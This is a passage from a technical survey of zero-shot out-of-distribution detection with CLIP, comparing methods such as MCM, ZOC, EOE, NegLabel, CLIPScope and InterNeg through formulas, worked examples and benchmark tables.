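An invented example with 100 ID labels shows why this can work better than the usual scale. In it, an ID photo matches two similar labels equally well, while an outlier weakly matches one.

| | ID photo | Outlier photo |
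|---|---|---|
| Best cosine | 0.30, for two labels | 0.24, for one label |
| Cosine of every other label | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Score at $\tau=0.01$ (scale 100) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Score at $\tau=1$ (scale 1) | 0.01125 | 0.01061 |

At a scale of 100, the two labels that match the ID photo well split the probability, so the outlier scores higher. At a scale of 1, the split has little effect, and the ID photo scores higher because its best label matches better than the outlier's.

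The published figures are consistent with this, although they don't isolate the effect of temperature. With ImageNet as the ID set, Wang and colleagues list an average AUROC of 74.68% for MSP and 90.76% for MCM. However, they took the MCM figure from Ming and colleagues and measured MSP on a CLIP model trained on different data. Raising $\tau$ above 1 should change little because the approximation is already close at $\tau=1$, and Ming and colleagues found similar results at $\tau=10$.

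### Why not use the largest cosine directly?

A simpler score would skip the softmax and use the largest cosine. Ming and colleagues prove that the softmax does at least as well if an outlier matches most ID labels about equally well. Formally, they assume that the outlier's second-largest cosine exceeds the average cosine of all ID labels except the best match by less than some small $\delta$.

Let $\lambda$ be the threshold for MCM and $\lambda^{\text{wo}}$ the threshold for the largest cosine. The theorem states that MCM accepts no more outliers than the largest cosine does if

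$$\tau>T=\frac{\lambda(K-1)\,(\lambda^{\text{wo}}+\delta-s_{(2)})}{K\lambda-1}$$

We can see why in a few steps. Suppose MCM accepts an outlier, so that $\sum_j e^{(s_j-s_{(1)})/\tau}\le 1/\lambda$. Since $e^u\ge 1+u$, the best label must lead the other $K-1$ labels by an average of at least $\tau(K\lambda-1)/(\lambda(K-1))$. By the assumption, this average lead is less than $s_{(1)}-s_{(2)}+\delta$. Combining the two gives

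$$s_{(1)}>s_{(2)}-\delta+\frac{\tau(K\lambda-1)}{\lambda(K-1)}$$

When $\tau$ is above $T$, the right-hand side is greater than $\lambda^{\text{wo}}$. A detector that used the simpler score, the largest cosine, would then accept the same outlier, so it would make every mistake of this kind that MCM makes.

Ming and colleagues check the condition for 100 ImageNet classes against iNaturalist. They read $\lambda^{\text{wo}}\approx0.26$, $\delta\approx0.03$, $s_{(2)}\approx0.23$ and $\lambda\approx0.011$ from their plots, which gives $T\approx0.65$, below 1. But the result is very sensitive to rounding, and if $\lambda$ were 0.0105, $T$ would be about 1.25 and the guarantee would not apply.

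A higher temperature doesn't fix this, because the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images moves closer to $1/K$ as $\tau$ rises. At $\tau=10$, $\lambda$ would be about 0.0101 and $T$ about 6, so the ratio of $\tau$ to $T$ hardly changes.

The experiments are better evidence for the softmax. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the ID set, it raised average AUROC from 83.59% to 90.77% and lowered FPR95 from 69.08% to 42.74%. (FPR95 here is the share of outliers that the detector accepts.)

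The softmax can slightly hurt detection on narrow ID sets. For the cat and dog breeds of Oxford-IIIT Pet, average AUROC was 99.95% with the largest cosine and 99.62% with MCM. This is probably because a photo of any dog matches many breed names fairly well, so subtracting the average cosine removes some of the evidence that the photo shows a pet.

### MCM on ImageNet

For the ImageNet test, Ming and colleagues used four outlier sets that share no categories with the ID classes: iNaturalist, the scene collections SUN and Places, and Textures (DTD). Each result below uses only the 1,000 ImageNet class names.

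| Outlier set | ViT-B/16: AUROC | ViT-B/16: FPR95 | ViT-L/14: AUROC | ViT-L/14: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 94.61% | 30.91% | 94.95% | 28.38% |
| SUN | 92.57% | 37.59% | 94.14% | 29.00% |
| Places | 89.77% | 44.69% | 92.00% | 35.42% |
| Textures | 86.11% | 57.77% | 84.88% | 59.88% |
| **Average** | **90.77%** | **42.74%** | **91.49%** | **38.17%** |

The AUROCs are respectable for a method with no training and no information about the outliers, but the error rates are high. With the smaller model, a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet photos also accepts 43% of the outliers. Averaging the text vectors of five templates, such as "a blurry photo of a ...", lowered the larger model's FPR95 from 38.17% to 35.23% without adding computation per image.

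Ming and colleagues say that MCM outperforms methods that need training, which is true of some of them. It did better than the larger version of Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned vision transformer, which reached 88.96%. That result is for their image classifier, as the table has no entry for CLIP with outlier names. But CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet did better than MCM when the researchers used the energy score, the log-sum-exp of the ID logits. It reached 92.26% with the smaller image encoder and 93.50% with the larger one.

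MCM works much better when there are few ID classes. Each additional ID label is another name that an outlier might match. Averaged over the same four outlier sets, FPR95 was 0.33% for ten ImageNet classes, 2.60% for 20, 32.58% for 100 and 42.74% for all 1,000.

MCM also has the weakness of all scores that compare ID labels only with each other. The truck photo that looked slightly like a dog had the same gap between its "cat" and "dog" similarities as a real dog photo, so with only those two labels, both photos get the same MCM score at any temperature.

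CLIPN addresses this by giving CLIP a second text encoder for phrases such as "a photo without a dog". Wang and colleagues trained this encoder and its "no" prompts for ten epochs on CC-3M, a large set of captioned images, using four graphics cards. CLIPN therefore doesn't meet the no-training condition, even though the training images don't come from the ID set and the trained encoder works with any list of ID names. It reached an average AUROC of 93.10% and an FPR95 of 31.10% on the same ImageNet test, but it used the differently trained CLIP model, so the new encoder may not account for all of the improvement over MCM.

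### Generating outlier labels from each image

Esmaeilpour and colleagues considered it impractical for a person to supply the outlier names, so their method, ZOC, generates them from the image itself. ZOC adds a text decoder that writes captions from the output of CLIP's image encoder. They built the decoder from BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, and trained it for 25 epochs on the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photos. CLIP stayed unchanged, but because the decoder needed training, ZOC is zero-shot only in the sense that it uses no images of the ID classes.

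For each new image, ZOC works as follows:

1. The decoder writes a caption one word at a time.
2. At each position, ZOC keeps the 35 most likely words instead of only the best one.
3. All these words together become the outlier labels for this image.
4. CLIP takes one softmax over the ID labels and the new labels, and the score is p(out).

The last step uses the 2021 calculation with a different list of outlier labels for each image. The method takes 35 words per position to get a variety of labels, because a single caption would supply only a few, most of them about the same object.

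In one example, the ID labels are "airplane", "automobile", "bird", "cat", "deer" and "dog", and the image shows a boat. The generated labels don't include "boat", but some of them match the image better than the ID labels do, so p(out) is high and ZOC correctly flags the image as an outlier.

The same process can cause errors on ID images, because the decoder describes whatever the image shows. When "espresso" is an ID label and the photo shows an espresso, the decoder generates "coffee", a more common word in COCO captions. In two of the three examples that Esmaeilpour and colleagues show, p(out) stays low. In the third, "coffee" and the other generated words together outweigh "espresso", and ZOC wrongly classifies the photo as an outlier. A person writing a fixed list of outlier labels for an espresso detector could leave out "coffee", but ZOC generates it for photos of espresso, where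 it is most likely to cause this error.

Using a separate outlier list for each image also makes scores harder to compare. If two images match the ID labels equally well but one gets twice as many equally close outlier labels, its $\Delta$ is lower by up to $\log 2\approx0.69$. This difference alone can change the order of the two images, whereas a change to a fixed list affects every image. Esmaeilpour and colleagues argue that function words such as "a" don't affect AUROC because they appear in every description, but this is only guaranteed if such words shift $\Delta$ equally for every image.

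The ZOC paper tests the method on five benchmarks that divide small photos into ID and outlier classes. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 use four non-animal classes of CIFAR-10 as ID and 10 or 50 animal classes of CIFAR-100 as outliers. The last column shows results for CAC, a detector that the team fine-tuned from CLIP's weights on ID images.

| Benchmark | ID and outlier classes | CLIP with MSP | ZOC | CLIP with CAC |
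|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 and 4 | 88.0% | 93.0% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 and 80 | 78.1% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 and 10 | 94.9% | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 and 50 | 95.0% | 97.6% | 95.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 and 180 | 80.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| **Average AUROC** | | **87.3%** | **91.0%** | **89.9%** |

ZOC beat MSP on every benchmark, which is good evidence that generated labels can help. But none of these benchmarks has more than 20 ID classes.

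In later work, Wang and colleagues call ZOC inflexible and unreliable when there are many ID classes, and Ming and colleagues point out that it can't guarantee that the generated labels don't overlap with the ID labels. Ming and colleagues also built a stronger version of ZOC with a better decoder and a filter, but MCM still beat it on every outlier set, even with only 20 ID classes.

Overlap should become more common as the ID list grows, since a list of 1,000 everyday things covers much of what might appear in a caption. But both groups were promoting a competing method, and neither includes ZOC in its ImageNet-1K results, so nobody has yet shown how large the problem is.

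### Asking a language model for likely outliers

*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), takes the outlier labels from a language model that sees only the ID names. The method, EOE, needs no training and no images to make the list. It uses a different prompt for each type of outlier:

| Expected outliers | What the prompt asks for | Labels requested |
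|---|---|---|
| Far | A summary of the ID classes as broad visual categories, then classes that look like these categories but aren't related to them | 500 in total |
| Near | For each ID class, similar-looking things from other domains | 3 per ID class |
| Fine-grained | Other members of the same group, such as birds, that aren't on the ID list | 500 in total |

"Fine-grained" here means that the ID classes and the outliers belong to the same group, for example 100 species of bird against 100 others.

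The far prompt starts with a summarising step so that it still works with long ID lists such as ImageNet's. For the near prompt, the team deleted generated names that exactly matched an ID name. When ImageNet-20 (20 ImageNet classes) was the ID set, they also removed names whose cosine similarity to an ID name was above 0.85, because otherwise the detector would have rejected too many ID images.

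The generated names don't have to include the real outlier class. For ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the language model generated "submarine", and CLIP matched photos of steam locomotives to it. In another test, CLIP matched photos of antelopes to "giraffe". Cao and colleagues therefore prompted the language model for classes that look similar to the in-distribution ones. Detection got worse when they prompted for arbitrary or dissimilar-looking classes instead.

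### A penalty for matching an outlier label

EOE doesn't use p(in). Its score takes the largest ID probability and subtracts part of the largest outlier probability, with both coming from one softmax over all $K+L$ labels:

$$S_{\text{EOE}}(x)=\max_{i\le K}\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+L}e^{s_j}}-\beta\max_{K<k\le K+L}\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+L}e^{s_j}}$$

$L$ is the number of generated labels, and Cao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25. The formula has no logit scale, which explains why it needs the second term, the penalty. Suppose there are ten ID labels and 30 outlier labels, all with a cosine of 0.20, and one outlier label rises to 0.30. Without the penalty, the score falls only from 0.02500 to 0.02493. At a scale of 100, the same change would have reduced it to about 0.00005. Outlier labels that appear only in the denominator therefore have very little effect on the EOE score, and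 the penalty gives a strong outlier match more influence.

With such small exponents, the score ranks images roughly by

$$m_{\text{in}}-\beta\,m_{\text{out}}-(1-\beta)\,\bar{s}$$

where $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ are the best cosines in the two lists and $\bar{s}$ is the average over all labels. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives MCM with a longer list. Setting it to 1 gives the difference between the best ID match and the best outlier match, the formula that Fort described in 2022.

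The table shows AUROC for different values of $\beta$. The first two results use ImageNet-1K as the ID set and 500 generated labels. The last averages two tests, one with ImageNet-10 as the ID set and ImageNet-20 as the outliers and one with the roles reversed, using three labels per ID class.

| $\beta$ | iNaturalist | Textures | Near-OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.62% | 86.56% | 98.28% |
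| 0.25 | 97.52% | 85.64% | 98.59% |
| 0.50 | 98.19% | 83.80% | 98.33% |
| 0.75 | 98.33% | 81.27% | 97.30% |
| 1 | 98.20% | 78.36% | 95.12% |

No single penalty strength is best for all outliers. A stronger penalty helped with plants and animals but hurt with textures, probably because the generated labels name objects and few describe surfaces such as striped cloth. The evidence for 0.25 also comes from the benchmarks on which Cao and colleagues report their results, so it may not be the best choice for other images.

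The difference score was the best of Ge and colleagues' scores when the outlier list named the actual test classes. With generated labels, the corresponding setting, $\beta=1$, was the worst in the near-OOD test, possibly because some generated names match ID images quite well and a full penalty makes those images look like outliers.

The number of generated labels and the choice of language model mattered less. On ImageNet-1K, average AUROC was 92.39% with 100 generated labels and 92.96% with 500. The main experiments used GPT-3.5, but LLaMA2-7B and Claude 2 gave a lower FPR95 in a comparison on ImageNet-10, so the method didn't depend on one particular language model.

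Across the four ImageNet outlier sets, EOE averaged 92.96% AUROC and 30.09% FPR95, while MCM, using the same CLIP model, averaged 90.77% and 42.77%. EOE therefore accepted substantially fewer outliers, using a list that takes a few prompts to write. Its AUROC was higher than MCM's on every set except Textures, where it was slightly lower.

### How much are the true names worth?

Cao and colleagues illustrate the value of outlier labels by comparing three sets of labels on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, with scene photos from Places as outliers. AUROC was 98.57% with the bird names alone, 99.88% with generated outlier labels added and 99.93% with the true names of the Places classes added instead. The generated labels gave about 96% of the improvement that the true names gave.

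But telling birds from scenery is easy and doesn't require outlier labels. In the same table, scoring images by their largest cosine with any bird name gives 99.91%, slightly more than EOE. The poor result for bird names alone comes from MCM, which subtracts the average match with all birds. So although outlier labels can fix MCM's result on this dataset, the comparison doesn't show that a detector needs them.

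The true names are worth much more in harder tests:

| ID set | Outliers | ID labels only (MCM) | Generated labels (EOE) | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | Places | 98.57% | 99.88% | 99.93% |
| ImageNet-1K | Places | 89.77% | 92.95% | 96.96% |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | 86.11% | 85.64% | 95.04% |
| ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 | each other | 98.29% | 98.59% | 99.87% |
| 50 kinds of food | 51 other kinds | 91.75% | 91.96% | 97.79% |
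| 100 bird species | 100 other species | 67.51% | 73.41% | 81.42% |

The generated labels brought less than half of the improvement that the true names did for ImageNet against Places, and almost none of it for the kinds of food. The gain from generated labels is therefore likely to be smaller than the gain Fort and colleagues found on CIFAR, especially when the outliers resemble the ID classes.

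On the bird species, AUROC was only 81.42% even with the correct name for every outlier, so CLIP must separate many of the species poorly. EOE's list of 500 other species probably included many of the 100 test species, but it also added hundreds of names that could match images of the ID birds. Averaged over all four fine-grained tests, EOE had barely higher AUROC than the largest cosine (81.82% against 81.77%), although its FPR95 was better (60.52% against 64.11%).

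### What the language model has to know

A developer using EOE has to choose a prompt, which requires knowing whether the outliers will be far, near or fine-grained. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests EOE this way, using the far prompt for ordinary outliers and the near prompt for hard ones. In real use, both kinds may appear together. Cao and colleagues call the restriction minor and report that the far prompt alone beat MCM in most of their tests.

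They also acknowledge that the language model may not recognise highly specialised or new ID classes. In that case, they suggest describing the classes' appearance in the prompt or using MCM instead. They also propose asking the model whether it recognises the classes, but a confident answer wouldn't guarantee a useful list of outlier labels.

A poor list of outlier labels can make detection worse than using no outlier labels. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, ran EOE on ImageNet-1K with labels from LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes both images and text. Average AUROC was between 82.69% and 83.56%, depending on how many broad categories they used. That is about nine points below the original EOE result with GPT-3.5 and about seven below the published result for MCM, which needs no outlier labels. The comparison isn't exact, since their MCM results on other datasets also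 differ from the published ones, but the gap is large enough that a developer should test the ID labels alone before trusting a generated list.

### Labels from models that can see images

Xu and colleagues tried to improve on EOE by showing images to the model that writes the labels. Their method, MM-OOD, works differently for near and far outliers.

For near-OOD detection, the method selects the photo of each ID class whose CLIP vector is closest to the class average. LLaVA then receives the photo with the class name and suggests similar-looking things from other domains. The example answers in the prompt include "gray wolf" for a husky and "balloons" for a basketball. For far-OOD detection, ID photos made the suggestions too similar to the ID classes, so the method first prompts for an outlier name, creates a picture of it with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and gives that picture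 to LLaVA for the final label.

On ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, average AUROC rose from 98.65% with EOE to 98.97% with MM-OOD, and FPR95 fell from 6.69% to 4.51%. This is a useful gain, but MM-OOD had labelled ID photos to choose from, which EOE doesn't need. On four far-OOD benchmarks, the averages were almost identical, at 99.51% for EOE and 99.56% for MM-OOD. Using the largest cosine as the score, with no outlier labels, gave 99.54%.

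On ImageNet-1K, MM-OOD improved on EOE by only 0.2 to 0.3 points and stayed below 84%. With bird species as the ID set, random dictionary words did nearly as well as MM-OOD's labels (98.57% against 98.69%). These far-OOD results give little reason to add an image generator.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ANTS*, use images that the detector has already received. They argue that EOE's near-OOD list contains many unhelpful labels, because real outliers usually resemble only some of the ID classes. Their method first applies an existing detector with negative labels and stores the images that look most like outliers. It then builds two lists:

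- For far outliers, a multimodal model describes each stored image in fewer than eight words, without using the ID name that CLIP assigned to it. One result is "A boat on water under a cloudy sky."
- For near outliers, the method finds the ID classes that CLIP has predicted most often. The multimodal model then suggests similar-looking classes for these, such as "Donut" and "Croissant" for a photo of food.

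Each list gives its own p(in), and the final score is a weighted average of the two. If the stored images have an average p(in) of $a$ with the descriptions and $b$ with the similar classes, the weight on the descriptions is

$$w=\frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}$$

For example, $a=0.2$ and $b=0.6$ give a weight of about 0.67. The list that rejects the stored images more strongly counts for more, and nobody has to specify in advance whether the outliers will be near or far. Zhu and colleagues report that this weighting lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by 3.1 points for far-OOD and 3.25 points for near-OOD.

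This advantage depends on having seen some of the outliers, and the method doesn't help detect the first one, which may matter most. A benchmark supplies thousands of outliers from the same dataset, so descriptions of early ones help detect later ones. But if a camera records only one strange object a month, its lowest-scoring images may be unusual ID photos. Descriptions of these would become outlier labels and lead the detector to reject similar ID photos later.

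### Comparing what the methods need

Li and colleagues classify CLIP-based detectors by whether they need training. But a detector that needs no training of its own can still depend on another large model or on extra images.

| Method | Needed besides CLIP and the ID names | New training | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | nothing | none | none |
| CLIPN | captioned images | second text encoder | training once, very little per image |
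| ZOC | captioned images | text decoder | training once, then a caption for every image |
| EOE | language model, expected type of outlier | none | prompts once per ID list |
| MM-OOD | multimodal model, plus ID photos or an image generator | none | prompts and image processing once per ID list |
| ANTS | multimodal model, earlier test images, negative labels | none | prompts while the system is running |

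EOE adds almost no computation at run time, because the text encoder processes the generated labels once and each image then needs only a few hundred more dot products. The far prompt covers all of ImageNet in one request, while the near prompt needs a separate answer for each of the 1,000 classes. MM-OOD is only slightly slower than EOE. In one Food-101 setting, Xu and colleagues measured about 125 minutes for MM-OOD and 120 for EOE on a single A100 graphics card.

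ZOC's computation is less convenient because it must run a 24-layer decoder for every image, even if a developer stores text vectors for the decoder's whole vocabulary in advance. That may be fast enough for a photo archive but too slow for a camera on a moving vehicle.

A fixed list from a language model is also easier to check than labels that change during use. A person can read it before deployment, delete names that overlap with the ID classes, and run the same tests as for a hand-written list. With ZOC or ANTS, the labels that cause an error may not exist until the image arrives.

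## Can outlier labels be mined from a dictionary?

A dictionary has words for most things that might appear in an image, so nobody has to guess which outliers will occur. However, many of its words name the ID classes or things similar to them, so a program has to decide which words to leave out. NegLabel (Jiang et al., 2024) takes its negative labels from the words whose CLIP text embeddings are far from those of the ID labels.

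### How NegLabel chooses its words

The candidates are tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet. NegLabel puts every candidate and every ID label into the template "The nice ..." and passes them through the text encoder. For a candidate $w$ with text vector $t_w$, it then computes

$$d(w)=\text{5th percentile of }\{-\cos(t_w,t_k)\}_{k=1}^{K}$$

The minus sign turns similarity into a distance. NegLabel keeps the 10,000 words with the largest $d(w)$. Selecting them takes a few minutes per ID list on one graphics card, and scoring adds about a millisecond per image.

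With 1,000 ID labels, the 5th percentile is roughly the distance to the 50th-closest label. A word for a kind of dog is close to more than 50 of ImageNet's 118 dog breeds, so it ranks low. But a synonym for an ID class with few relatives could rank high, because one close match barely affects the 5th percentile. Jiang and colleagues chose the percentile so that a few unusual ID labels wouldn't distort the distance. Using the closest label instead lowered average AUROC on ImageNet only from 94.21% to 93.97%.

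NegLabel uses the p(in) score from 2021, with the mined words as outlier labels and a logit scale of 100. Its only addition is to split the words into 100 groups and average the scores. It trains nothing and uses no images to choose the words.

### Where the improvement on ImageNet comes from

These results are for CLIP ViT-B/16 with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the ID set. FPR95 again treats ID as the positive class. The MCM figures come from the same comparison and differ slightly from those in the original MCM paper.

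| Outlier set | MCM: AUROC | MCM: FPR95 | NegLabel: AUROC | NegLabel: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 94.59% | 32.20% | 99.49% | 1.91% |
| SUN | 92.25% | 38.80% | 95.49% | 20.53% |
| Places | 90.31% | 46.20% | 91.64% | 35.59% |
| Textures | 86.12% | 58.50% | 90.22% | 43.56% |
| **Average** | **90.82%** | **43.93%** | **94.21%** | **25.40%** |

NegLabel did better on every set, but the improvement was uneven. It rejected almost all the iNaturalist photos but accepted more than a third of those from Places.

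Jiang and colleagues also tested the parts separately. With 10,000 random WordNet words in a single softmax, average AUROC was 91.95%, slightly better than MCM. Choosing distant words instead raised it by about two points to 93.76%, and grouping the words raised it further to 94.21%.

The template mattered even more than the selection rule. With the usual "A photo of a ...", NegLabel reached an AUROC of only 91.34%, half a point above MCM, with an FPR95 of 36.78%. Jiang and colleagues give no result for MCM with "The nice ...", so the comparison doesn't show how much of NegLabel's lead comes from the negative labels. They also compared templates, temperatures and list lengths on the same four outlier sets they used for the main result, so the published figures may be somewhat optimistic.

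The appendix also tests ZOC on ImageNet-1K, which earlier comparisons did not. Jiang and colleagues upgraded the method by having LLaVA describe each image and ChatGPT remove words too similar to the ID names. This version averaged 81.79% AUROC and accepted 85.19% of the outliers as ID. Jiang and colleagues built this version of a competing method themselves, but the result supports the earlier concern that labels generated for each image overlap with a long ID list.

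### Why more words should help

To explain why a long list of negative labels helps, Jiang and colleagues analyze a simplified detector that only counts matches. Suppose an ID image matches each negative label with probability $p_1$, an outlier matches each with a higher probability $p_2$, and the matches are independent. With $M$ labels, the average counts are $Mp_1$ and $Mp_2$. The gap grows in proportion to $M$, while the random variation in each count grows only with $\sqrt{M}$.

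If the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, a normal approximation gives

$$\text{FPR95}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}-\sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p_1=0.05$ and $p_2=0.08$, for example, FPR95 is about 59% for 100 labels, 1.5% for 1,000 and practically zero for 10,000. Many weak clues add up to a strong one.

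Real words aren't independent clues. A photo that matches "fern" probably also matches the names of many kinds of fern, so the hundredth plant name adds little new information. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their results show it clearly:

| Number of words | AUROC, most distant words | AUROC, random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.16% | 90.27% |
| 200 | 89.61% | 90.80% |
| 1,000 | 91.60% | 91.67% |
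| 2,000 | 93.01% | 91.84% |
| 10,000 | 94.21% | 92.01% |
| 20,000 | 93.85% | 92.09% |
| 50,000 | 92.70% | 92.16% |

For short lists, random words work at least as well as the most distant ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the most distant words are far from both ID images and outliers, so they do little to distinguish them. The result for 100 distant words may partly be an artefact, since splitting them into 100 groups leaves one word per group, and AUROC was close to 53% on all four outlier sets. Beyond 10,000 words, selecting by distance means including words closer to the ID labels, and the advantage over random selection shrinks.

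They also tested the counting detector itself, treating a cosine similarity of at least 0.25 as a match. Its average AUROC was 78.12%, well below MCM's. The argument is therefore a reason to use many words, but we can't use it to predict how well NegLabel will work.

### What does grouping do?

A list of 10,000 equally distant outlier labels lowered the p(in) of a clear ID image to 0.23 in the earlier calculation. Grouping avoids this. If $A$ is the total of the exponentials for the ID labels and $B_g$ is the total for group $g$, the score with $G$ groups is

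$$\bar p(\text{in}\mid x)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{A}{A+B_g}$$

Each group contains all the ID labels but only 100 negative labels. When the matching ID label leads every negative label by 0.08, each group's score is $2981/(2981+100)\approx0.97$, so the average is also about 0.97.

Grouping also changes the effect of a single close match. In the table, the ordinary negative labels are 0.08 below the best ID label, except in the second row, where they are 0.02 below.

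| Image | One softmax with 10,000 labels | 100 groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ID image, no close negative label | 0.23 | 0.968 |
| Outlier that is about equally close to all labels | 0.0007 | 0.069 |
| ID image, one negative label ties with the ID label | 0.19 | 0.963 |
| Outlier, one negative label leads the best ID label by 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.958 |

The third row shows the intended benefit. An ID image that happens to match one negative label loses at most one hundredth of its score, because the match affects only one group.

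The last row shows the drawback of grouping. If the list contains exactly the right name for an outlier and no similar names, that name also affects only one group. A single softmax decisively rejects the image, whereas grouping scores it almost as high as an ID image. If the best ID label led the ordinary negative labels by 0.085 instead of 0.08, the outlier would score higher than the ID image in the third row. Grouping therefore works best when outliers match many negative labels, as a plant photo would match many plant names.

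On ImageNet, grouping helped overall, lowering FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%. The number of groups hardly mattered, as AUROC stayed between 94.16% and 94.23% with 50 to 1,000 groups. With random words, grouping raised AUROC by only 0.06 points. If a developer adds a few carefully chosen names to a mined list, grouping them with the rest could cancel most of their effect.

### Adding words close to the ID classes

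Words far from the ID labels may not help much in detecting near-OOD images. If the ID class is "husky", the word "wolf" is more useful than the name of a fern, but NegLabel's rule ranks the fern higher. *CLIPScope* (Fu, Patel and colleagues, 2024) therefore keeps both the $M$ nouns farthest from the ID labels and the $M$ nouns nearest to them, measuring distance in the same way as NegLabel.

Some of the nearest words will be synonyms of ID labels, which could make ID images look like outliers. Fu and colleagues try to compensate with two quantities that don't depend on the mined words:

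$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{p_1\,p_2}{p_0}$$

$p_1$ is the MSP over the ID labels alone, and $p_2$ is p(in) computed with the mined words and without grouping. Their product is the largest ID probability in the combined softmax, a score that Ge and colleagues proposed earlier. The new part is $p_0$, the share of earlier images that CLIP assigned to the same ID class. CLIPScope updates this share after every image, so the score depends on the order of the images.

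To justify dividing by $p_0$, Fu and colleagues assume, in the absence of other information, that an image is equally likely to be an outlier whichever ID class CLIP assigns it to. A class that CLIP chooses often will then contain more outliers, so they lower its scores. But under this assumption the class also contains proportionally more ID images, so its frequency is no reason to trust an individual image less.

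The division can still help on a benchmark. ImageNet's test photos are spread evenly over the classes, so if CLIP predicts one class unusually often, some of those predictions are probably for outliers. Real images are rarely so balanced. Suppose huskies appear in 1% of a camera's images and teapots in 0.1%. If $p_1p_2$ is 0.9 for a photo of each, the husky photo scores 90 and the teapot photo scores 900. A single threshold could then reject huskies because they are common.

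CLIPScope needs no training or labelled ID images, but it uses information from the images it has already processed. Its average AUROC on the four ImageNet outlier sets is 95.30%, about a point above NegLabel's. The two methods differ in both word list and score, so this comparison doesn't show whether the nearby words helped.

### Condensing the list into prototypes

Another way to handle synonyms is to stop using individual words. Ding and Pang (2024), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure*, start with 11,508 common nouns and replace them with a small number of average vectors, or prototypes:

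1. They fit a Gaussian mixture model, a standard clustering method, to the nouns' text vectors and take the centres of 500 clusters.
2. They compare each centre with its most similar ID label and keep the 50 centres that are farthest away.
3. They divide the ID labels into five clusters and select the 30 labels at the edge of each.
4. They mix each of these 150 labels with its nearest prototype, always giving the prototype more than half the weight.

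The last step produces vectors between the ID classes and the distant prototypes. These vectors don't have to correspond to any word, but they serve a similar purpose to CLIPScope's nearby nouns.

The method, Outlier Label Exposure (OLE), adds the 200 vectors to the softmax in CLIPN. Fitting the clusters requires no neural network training or ID images, but the tested system isn't training-free because it relies on CLIPN's trained text encoder.

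| Added to CLIPN | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 93.10% | 31.10% |
| all 11,508 nouns | 91.82% | 35.60% |
| all 500 prototypes | 92.71% | 31.45% |
| only the 50 distant prototypes | 94.23% | 26.51% |
| distant prototypes and mixed vectors | 94.51% | 24.12% |

The raw list made CLIPN worse, and clustering alone didn't fix this. Removing the prototypes closest to the ID labels made the largest difference, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that the choice of words matters. A useful list can also be short, since 50 averaged vectors did much better than all the nouns they came from.

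### Is distance between texts the wrong criterion?

NegLabel selects negative labels by comparing words with ID labels, but its score compares words with images. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, argue that this mismatch leads to poorly chosen negative labels. CLIP's training aligned images with texts but did not directly compare texts with each other, so a word that is far from "Triceratops" as text may still match a photo of one. In one of their examples, an ID photo of a triceratops matches the negative label "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than its own class name.

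Their method, InterNeg, compares candidate words with photos. For each ID class $i$, it averages the CLIP vectors of 16 random training photos to get $\bar v_i$. It keeps a word $w$ only if, for every class,

$$\cos(t_w,\bar v_i)<\cos(t_i,\bar v_i)$$

InterNeg discards any candidate word that matches a class's photos at least as well as the class's own name does. It then ranks the remaining words by their average match to the ID photos and keeps the 2,000 worst matches.

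For ImageNet, this takes 16,000 labelled ID photos. Xu, Xu and colleagues list InterNeg among the zero-shot methods because it doesn't train CLIP on them, but it isn't zero-shot for a user who has only the class names. They report that four photos per class are enough to beat the closest competing method and that one is too few.

InterNeg also creates new negative labels at test time. If an image scores below 0.35, the method treats it as a confident outlier and builds a text input to match it, starting with "a photo of" followed by random vectors in place of words. It then adjusts those vectors until the text encoder's output is close to the image's embedding. The result becomes a negative label for later images if it passes the same test against the ID photos. InterNeg stores up to 2,000 of these labels. CLIP's weights never change, but the method runs an optimisation for some test images.

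The ablation separates the two ideas. "Text" means the method measured distance from the ID labels, and "photos" means it measured distance from the ID photos.

| Dictionary words chosen by | Labels created from test images, filtered by | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| text | none | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| photos | none | 94.56% | 24.12% |
| text | text | 95.89% | 20.84% |
| photos | text | 96.22% | 19.99% |
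| text | photos | 97.11% | 14.76% |
| photos | photos | 97.43% | 14.04% |

Choosing the dictionary words by photos improved AUROC by only about 0.3 points in each comparison, so Xu, Xu and colleagues are right that text distance isn't ideal, but it was a minor problem on this benchmark. Photos were more useful for filtering the labels created from test images, where they cut FPR95 by about six points. This makes sense because when the method misclassifies an ID photo as an outlier, the resulting label closely matches ID images.

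Most of the total gain comes from using test images, which raises the same concern as with ANTS about outliers that appear rarely. Xu, Xu and colleagues report that InterNeg beat AdaNeg, an earlier method that also stores test images, on every mixture they tested, from 100 outliers per ID image to 1,000 ID images per outlier. The order of the images had little effect, with AUROC between 97.38% and 97.51% over five random orders.

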